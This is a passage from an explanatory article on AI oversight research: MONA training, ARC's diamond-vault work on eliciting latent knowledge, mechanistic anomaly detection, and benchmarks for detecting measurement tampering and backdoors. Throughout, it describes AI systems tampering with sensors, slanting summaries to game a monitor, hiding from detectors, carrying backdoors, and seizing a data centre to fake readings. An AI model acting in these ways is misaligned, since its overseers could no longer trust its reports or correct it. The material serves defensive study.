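| Overseer scores steps without seeing results | step-by-step rewards with ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
| Scores depend on results | ordinary reinforcement learning on outcomes | myopic training with outcome-based approval |

The loan experiment compared the two cells in the top row. Both models received the same rewards at each step, so the monitor gave neutral and slanted summaries the same score of 0. In ordinary training, the summary also gets credit for the reward from the decision that follows, which averages 0.4 after a neutral summary and could reach 1 after a slanted one. Under MONA, both summaries still score 0, so the model gains nothing by slanting the summary.

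### The limits of foresight

An agent trained this way can't learn a plan whose value the overseer fails to see. Suppose the robot could scare off thieves with a sound too high for people to hear, but the owner thought this was pointless. The owner would rate the sound no higher than idling, however well it worked. The researchers give the example of move 37 in the second game played by AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. The move looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant, and an agent trained with MONA would probably not have found it.

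Judging an action before its consequences arrive doesn't limit the agent to what the overseer could do, because it is often easier to judge a plan than to think of one. *MONA* also proves that if approval equals the value of letting a given expert take over after the next step, the trained agent's expected return is at least as high as the expert's. Ordinary reinforcement learning would usually get a higher return than either, so MONA makes most sense for people who don't trust the reward they would be maximising.

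Tricks that take a single step remain possible. In the programming task, a model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, and only the penalty for long code made this unattractive. In the gridworld, if the camera were already blocked and a second box stood one push from the hole, that push would immediately earn a reward of 1. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive, for example by making an action sound better than it is. Designers can make each step small enough to judge reliably and too small to do serious harm, but for a very capable agent such steps might be too short to be practical.

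Removing the incentive also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A model may still pursue a multi-step trick because of a character that its developers gave it or because the first step happens to earn approval. A longer planning horizon doesn't always earn more reward, either. In one constructed decision problem, looking one step ahead earns 91 and looking two steps ahead earns −91.

Because of these drawbacks, they advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, since they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' mistakes. They expect this to become harder to rely on as agents improve, and they compare training against a weak monitor to breeding bacteria with a weak antibiotic. In REALab, the agent trained against the detector became better at hiding, which suggests their concern is justified.

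### When approval starts to follow results

MONA's protection depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. The MONA paper describes methods ranging from the safest to one that gives no protection.

| How the overseer estimates an action's value | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | the agent can use only plans the overseer could carry out |
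| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | the overseer may misjudge it |
| Asks a prediction market | traders may bet on a trick they have noticed and the overseer hasn't |
| Finishes the task themselves in a simulator | the agent may nudge the overseer into completing a trick |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | any trick that works in the simulator earns approval |
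| Lets the agent finish in the real world | this is ordinary reinforcement learning |

They tried something close to the fourth method in the loan task. A frozen copy of the model, which training could not change, made a decision from each summary, and the summary's approval depended on that decision. The model being trained soon learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen copy's decisions depended on nationality, even though the copy was not told the nationality. The trained model could exploit how the frozen copy already responded to tone, even though the two had no way to agree on a code.

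An overseer could make the same mistake gradually by learning from experience. Suppose the diamond's owner starts scoring plans by how often the camera showed a diamond after similar plans, minus the cost. The scores then match the original rewards, so faking scores highest again. The owner still scores each plan before the robot acts, but tonight's photograph can now raise the score of the next similar plan. As with the riggable learning processes, the agent can influence the evidence that sets its goal.

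But an overseer who never learned from results would not know what works. One solution would be to learn only from results the owner has checked another way, such as by lifting the diamond off its pedestal.

Heath began to test approval that comes from a learned model. One classifier predicted whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour, another predicted whether it would lead to hacking, and the approval was the difference between the two predictions. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and mostly ran each configuration once. Because the agent seldom pushed even one box into the hole, it had little chance to hack by pushing in two, so the absence of hacking is almost no evidence that learned approval is safe.

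The design also loses part of MONA's appeal, because someone has to know what hacking looks like to train the second classifier, whereas the original overseer only had to know how to do the task properly. Longer training could show whether agents learn the task under this kind of approval or find tricks that the classifiers miss.

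## Telling an intended mechanism from a tampered one

Heath's second classifier needed examples of hacking, and most of the earlier designs needed a causal graph drawn in advance. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation headed by Paul Christiano, has looked for methods that need neither. It starts from the idea that a capable AI may already have the information its overseer lacks.

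### The vault and its two reporters

In a 2021 ARC report, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting an AI to report what it knows even when its sensors would not show it. Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what the cameras will show. To do this well, it has to track what happens in the vault, including whether someone has put a picture in front of a camera. The owner therefore trains a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer "Is the diamond there?"

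The owner can train the reporter only on cases where people are sure of the answer. At least two reporters do equally well on those cases. One gives the true answer, and the other gives the answer a person would give after looking at the cameras.

| What happens | Cameras show | Truthful reporter | Reporter that imitates a person | Can people label it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | diamond | yes | yes | yes |
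| A thief takes it in plain view | empty pedestal | no | no | yes |
| A thief takes it and leaves a picture in front of the camera | diamond | no | yes | no |

More examples like the first two rows would not distinguish the reporters. If people labelled the last row, they would write "yes", which favours the imitator. User2's labels favoured the button over the strawberry in the same way.

Asking a language model directly has a similar weakness. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) expect that a model asked about a hard case would tend to answer with what people believe, because its training text contains no examples of that question being answered using superhuman understanding.

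### Asking why a prediction looks good

In 2022, Christiano proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which doesn't require the AI to answer questions about the diamond. It asks whether a good-looking prediction comes about for the same reason as in trusted cases:

1. Collect cases in which the overseer is confident that nobody tampered with the sensors.
2. Find an explanation of why the predictor expects good readings in those cases.
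3. When a new plan also leads to a prediction of good readings, check whether the same explanation accounts for it.
4. If it doesn't, flag the plan.

Suppose the vault has a camera, a scale and a light sensor, and each gives a positive reading in half of the trusted cases. If the readings were independent, all three would be positive together in one case out of eight. Instead, they are positive together in half the cases, because all three depend on whether the diamond is there. A predictor that has learned this pattern probably works out whether the diamond is there and uses that to predict all three readings. Now suppose a plan removes the diamond, tapes up a photograph, puts lead on the scale and shines a lamp at the light sensor. The predicted readings still agree, but only because the plan includes a separate step to produce each one.

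Roger and colleagues illustrate the check with an imaginary robot, Rob, who understands the predictor only as it works on trusted cases. Rob follows the calculation behind one reading and then guesses the others. In a genuine case, he recognises the step that represents the diamond and guesses that the other readings will be positive. In a tampered case, he doesn't recognise the steps behind the first reading, so he can't guess the rest.

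Suhr and colleagues' method for telling faulty readings from changed mechanisms uses recorded values and a causal graph. The kind of anomaly detection Christiano proposed examines the calculations inside a model, so an overseer could apply it to a plan before anyone carries it out. It also uses the trusted cases as the standard, so nobody has to define the "right" causal route, which philosophers failed to do for deviant causal chains. But someone still has to decide when two calculations count as the same mechanism.

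### A number that passes for the wrong reason

ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, a follow-up to Christiano's proposal, looks for a case where two mechanisms give the same result and are hard to tell apart. Its best candidate comes from number theory.

The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime. It picks a smaller number a, computes aⁿ and divides by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. For n = 7 and a = 3, 3⁷ is 2,187, which leaves a remainder of 3, so 7 passes. For n = 15 and a = 2, 2¹⁵ is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8, so 15 fails. A prime passes for every a. Most other numbers fail for some a, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, always pass.

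The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes for the following reasons:

1. If p is a prime that doesn't divide a, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. This is Fermat's little theorem.
2. For the primes 3, 11 and 17, p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16. All three divide 560, so a⁵⁶⁰ also leaves 1 when divided by any of these primes that doesn't divide a.
3. Multiplying by a shows that a⁵⁶¹ and a leave the same remainder for each of the three primes. If one of the primes divides a, both remainders are 0.
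4. So 3, 11 and 17 all divide a⁵⁶¹ − a. Because they are different primes, their product, 561, divides it too.

A number n greater than 1 passes for every a exactly when p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime p that divides n, and n has no repeated prime factor. ARC's post gives only the first condition, but the second is also necessary. For example, 9 meets the first condition because its only prime factor is 3, and 2 divides 8. It still fails for a = 2, because 2⁹ is 512, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 9, not 2.

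A prime n meets the first condition trivially, because its only prime factor is n, and n − 1 divides itself. The test gives the same result for 561 for a different reason, which is that three separate divisions leave no remainder.

There are 78,498 primes below a million and only 43 Carmichael numbers, so a randomly chosen number in that range that passes the Fermat test for every a is almost certainly prime. This inference can fail if someone searched for the number using other criteria. For example, if we search for a number above 3 that always passes and is also divisible by 3, no prime qualifies, and the first result is the Carmichael number 561. Similarly, tampering might be rare among all possible plans but common among those that produce good readings with little effort, so an AI that searches for such plans could end up tampering.

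| Number theory | The vault |
|---|---|
| The Fermat test | the predicted sensor readings |
| n is prime | the diamond is there |
| n is a Carmichael number | someone has tampered with the sensors |
| Searching for a passing number with an extra property | searching for a good-looking plan that is also cheap |

Mathematicians can separate the two kinds of number quickly with the Miller–Rabin test. For 561, the test starts with a⁵⁶⁰ and keeps halving the exponent. When a = 2, both 2⁵⁶⁰ and 2²⁸⁰ leave 1 when divided by 561, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67, so the square of 67 leaves 1. If 561 were prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 would be 1 and 560, so 561 can't be prime.

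The example still worries Christiano because an AI might learn something like the Fermat test and have no way to get from it to the better test. People were in that position until the 1970s. A general method for improving the Fermat test automatically would have to find what mathematicians had missed, without using any facts about numbers.

### If nobody could tell the mechanisms apart

Suppose no efficient procedure could tell a prediction based on a real diamond from one based on tampering. The predictor would still forecast the readings correctly in both cases. In a sense it would contain no knowledge of which case applied, but an AI that used it to plan could still choose to tamper.

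Training a truthful reporter would then fail, whatever reward the owner offered for honesty, because there would be nothing for the reporter to learn. Interpretability research, which studies the calculations inside a model, would fail for the same reason. Someone can understand every step of the Fermat test, and know why primes and Carmichael numbers both pass, without being able to say which kind a particular large number is. Interpretability research can help find a way to tell the intended mechanism from the tampered one if training has missed it, but only if such a way exists.

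ARC discusses three fallbacks. The first is to make fooling the sensors harder than doing the task. Owners could install many different sensors and use other AI systems to look for weaknesses. They could reject a plan if its records looked at all suspicious, even without proof of tampering. However, an AI may be able to exploit the definition of a sensor reading. If a reading is whatever ends up in a database, an AI that seizes the data centre can write any reading it likes. Christiano also finds it frightening to rely on physical defences alone to stop the most capable systems, if those systems would tamper whenever they could.

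Another possibility is to make the sensors hard to fool by accident and then catch deliberate attempts. Even if the predictor can't distinguish tampering from success, the planner, the part of the AI that proposes plans, might only find a plan that fools the sensors by "trying" to tamper, and that effort could be detectable. But the planner might find such a plan without distinguishing the two either.

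The last fallback is to assume that the AI knows what is going on and then check that assumption. Unlike the bare fact that a number is prime, a diamond in a vault has parts, a history and many effects, and an AI that understands these should be able to tell whether the diamond is there. Developers could monitor how hard it is to get honest answers to such questions and treat growing difficulty as a warning. This approach needs a definition of knowledge, which nobody has yet supplied.

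### ARC's work since then

In that post, Christiano gave roughly a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. He knew of no clear counterexample, but the claim would apply to every kind of computation, and counterexamples are hard to look for without a precise definition of "distinct". The figure dates from shortly after his 2022 proposal, and ARC's priorities have since changed.

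*Low Probability Estimation*, by a former ARC researcher, describes two planned uses for ARC's explanations of neural networks: detecting anomalies and estimating how likely a model is to do something rare and catastrophic. In 2025, according to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the organisation adopted the more concrete goal of outperforming random sampling, which estimates a network's average output by running it on many inputs. ARC wants to calculate the average from the network's weights instead, and can already do so more efficiently than sampling for some simple random networks. It has also launched a public contest to improve these calculations.

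*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a May 2026 post by one of ARC's researchers, lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan that is "mostly on the back burner". The post says that nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and it raises a difficulty for any method that inspects a finished network. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone could scramble a network's weights this way, nobody could find the network's mechanisms by examining the weights. ARC's answer is to watch the network during training and record each structure as it forms.

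Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In his post *returning to arc* (2026), he bases the plan on two bets. He thinks it very likely that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI that is superhuman in most areas makes its work obsolete. The earlier 20% estimate was for a different question, so the two figures don't show that he has become more pessimistic.

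Paul Christiano still expects explanations to help define training objectives in terms of what causes a good result, but he says ARC has spent little time on this recently because finding explanations at all is probably the harder part. He was still head of ARC in November 2026, when *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarised his view that no current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence.

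### The measurement tampering benchmark

Other researchers have tested simpler detectors that don't require a theory of explanations. In 2023, Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research published the first experiments on measurement tampering. Each of their four datasets has a trusted part, in which the measurements are always right, and an untrusted part, in which the measurements are sometimes all positive even though the outcome is bad. The detector has no access to the true outcomes.

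In the diamond dataset, each case is a short computer program. The vault is a list that starts with a diamond in it, and the measurements are the vault's greatest shine and hardness, and its printed description. In one tampered case, the code removes the diamond, leaves a rock that is just as hard, and changes the vault's functions so that the vault reports the right shine and description.

The researchers scored each detector by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random genuine case and a random tampered case in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. They compared the results with simple baselines and with a detector trained on the true outcomes, which served as a ceiling.

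| Dataset | Measurements | Tampered or false case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | three properties of the vault | code removes the diamond and fakes all three | four techniques beat the baselines |
| Generated stories | three checks by an auditor on an AI's profits | the AI in the story deceives the auditor | the best technique beat the baselines but stayed far below the ceiling |
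| Text properties | three features of an edited text | unrelated edits produce the same features | the best technique beat the baselines but stayed below the ceiling |
| Function correctness | the results of a program's tests | a faulty program passes them all | no technique beat the baselines |

The paper contradicts itself about the diamond dataset, saying in one place that the techniques came close to the ceiling and in another that they did not.

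The most successful technique overall used failed tampering to help detect successful tampering. If a plan fakes the hardness but not the shine, the measurements disagree. A detector can learn to recognize the model's internal state in such cases, then look for similar states when all the measurements agree. In the two datasets with the worst results, disagreement is not strong evidence of tampering, since a faulty program may pass some tests and fail others without any tampering. Roger and colleagues were unsure whether this explains the poor results.

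The researchers also excluded cases from the diamond test set if the diamond was there but at least one measurement would have been positive without it. This would happen if someone taped a photograph over the lens but the diamond stayed in place. The results therefore show how well the detectors found false readings, but not how well they found true readings produced in the wrong way. The researchers did not train any agent to evade the detectors either.

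### Alice, Bob and the limits of simple detectors

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested anomaly detectors on models trained to behave differently depending on the name in a question. The models were trained to answer correctly if the name was Alice or one of a group of similar names, and to use a faulty rule if it was Bob or a name from another group. The detectors learned from easy questions with Alice-like names and then had to pick out Bob-like cases among hard questions with new names.

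Most of the detectors measured how far a model's internal activity was from its activity on trusted questions. The table gives AUROC scores for five of the ten tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
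| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 |

The last of these tasks, science questions and logical inference are not fair tests for Llama, because it had not learned to treat Alice and Bob differently on them. But Llama had learned the difference for populations and sentiment, and the detectors still did badly. The "best" columns also overstate how useful the detectors would be, because the researchers identified the best score using the right answers, which an overseer choosing a detector would not have.

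No detector worked well on every task. Some detectors used the model's activity, and others used estimates of how changing that activity would affect the answer. The two kinds gave partly independent signals, but simply combining them did not improve the results. Detectors usually scored higher on an earlier version of the data that used only the names Alice and Bob, probably in part because they detected the name rather than the faulty reasoning.

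### Detection by functional attribution

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, published in April 2026, use a different signal. They make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how much each change disturbs its answers. If two answers depend on the same mechanism, the same changes should disturb both. The score for a new case x is

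score(x) = average over trusted cases z of Corr(loss on z, loss on x),

where the loss measures how far the altered model has moved from its original answer, and a low score is suspicious. A small invented example shows the idea:

| | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 | Correlation with trusted case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on a trusted case | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | – |
| Loss on a normal case | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
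| Loss on an anomalous case | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

Keenan and colleagues tested the method mainly on backdoors, which are hidden rules that change a model's behaviour when a trigger appears. In their language models, the trigger produced a fixed hostile reply. They compared the method's AUROC scores with those of four detectors that examine a model's internal activity.

| Backdoor in Gemma 2 2B | Best of the four other detectors | Functional attribution |
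|---|---|---|
| A set phrase, after 4,096 training examples | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography suggesting that the user is a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A set phrase, in a model trained to hide the difference in its activity | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The rating used for image models rises when a defence stops attacks and falls when the model loses accuracy. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. When 5% of the training images carried the trigger, functional attribution averaged 0.93 and the best existing defence averaged 0.83. When only 0.1% did, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59, so neither defence was much better than doing nothing.

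The method also scored a perfect 1.0 on models trained with Alice's and Bob's arithmetic. Some of Johnston and colleagues' simpler detectors had already reached 1.0 on addition, in a harder test that moved from easy questions to hard ones, so the new result is not clearly an advance.

These results are strong for backdoors, but they leave two gaps for an overseer worried about tampering. The model that learned to hide its backdoor was trained against a detector of internal activity, not functional attribution, so the experiment doesn't show how well functional attribution would work on a model trained to evade it. Predicting a tampered reading may also share more of its mechanism with predicting a normal one than a backdoor shares with normal behavior. For example, a model still needs most of its information about cameras to predict what one will show with a photograph over the lens.

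The method is also slow. It took about 12 seconds per case on Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the other detectors, and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector on every case and using theirs to check the flagged ones.

### When a new method is legitimate

A good new method differs from the trusted cases, just as tampering does. Suppose the robot guarded the diamond by patrolling on every trusted night, and now proposes to scare off thieves with a high-pitched sound. The diamond would stay safe for a new reason, so a detector that flags anything new would raise a false alarm.

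The natural reply is to compare only part of the mechanism. The sound changes how the robot's action affects the diamond, but the diamond still produces the reading in the usual way. The photograph changes how the reading comes about. In the causal graph, the detector should let the path from the action (A) to the diamond (D) vary and check that the path from D to the reading (O) stays the same.

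Without a drawn graph, however, the detector has to find where the predictor represents the diamond. Rob the robot can accept the sound only if the predictor uses the same internal step to do this for familiar and unfamiliar plans. Roger and colleagues warn that it might use entirely different calculations for unfamiliar plans, in which case the sound and the photograph would both look strange. One of their techniques relied on the assumption that tampered cases would look stranger than new but genuine ones. It beat the baselines on the stories but remained well short of the ceiling.

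Functional attribution also reacts to novelty. Keenan and colleagues adapted it to recognise images unlike those the model had trained on, and it separated them from familiar images with an AUROC of up to 0.94. An overseer looking for tampering would therefore get many false alarms from images that were only unfamiliar. In one experiment, unfamiliar and backdoored images formed separate groups, so it may be possible to sort alarms by type, but someone would still have to examine each group and decide what it contained.

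Suppose that out of 1,000 plans with good predicted readings, 50 use a new, legitimate method and 5 tamper with the sensors. A detector that flags all 55 misses no tampering, but 50 of its 55 alarms are false. The owner could reject every flagged plan, but that would give up the 50 good ones and confine the AI to familiar methods, like Yudkowsky's conservative AI. Or people could review the 55 plans, if they can understand them.

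Reviewers could add the plans they approve to the trusted cases, so the same method doesn't raise an alarm again. But if they approve a tampered plan by mistake, the detector will learn to treat that kind of tampering as normal. When Keenan and colleagues put backdoored images into 5% of the trusted set, AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878 for one version of their detection method and from 0.984 to 0.931 for another.

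Even if the detector checks only the path from the diamond to the reading, it might flag some legitimate changes. A repaired camera produces its reading in a new way, so the detector might flag the repair as well as the photograph. To tell them apart, the owner would still have to remove the diamond and see what the camera shows, or trust the AI's prediction of what it would show.
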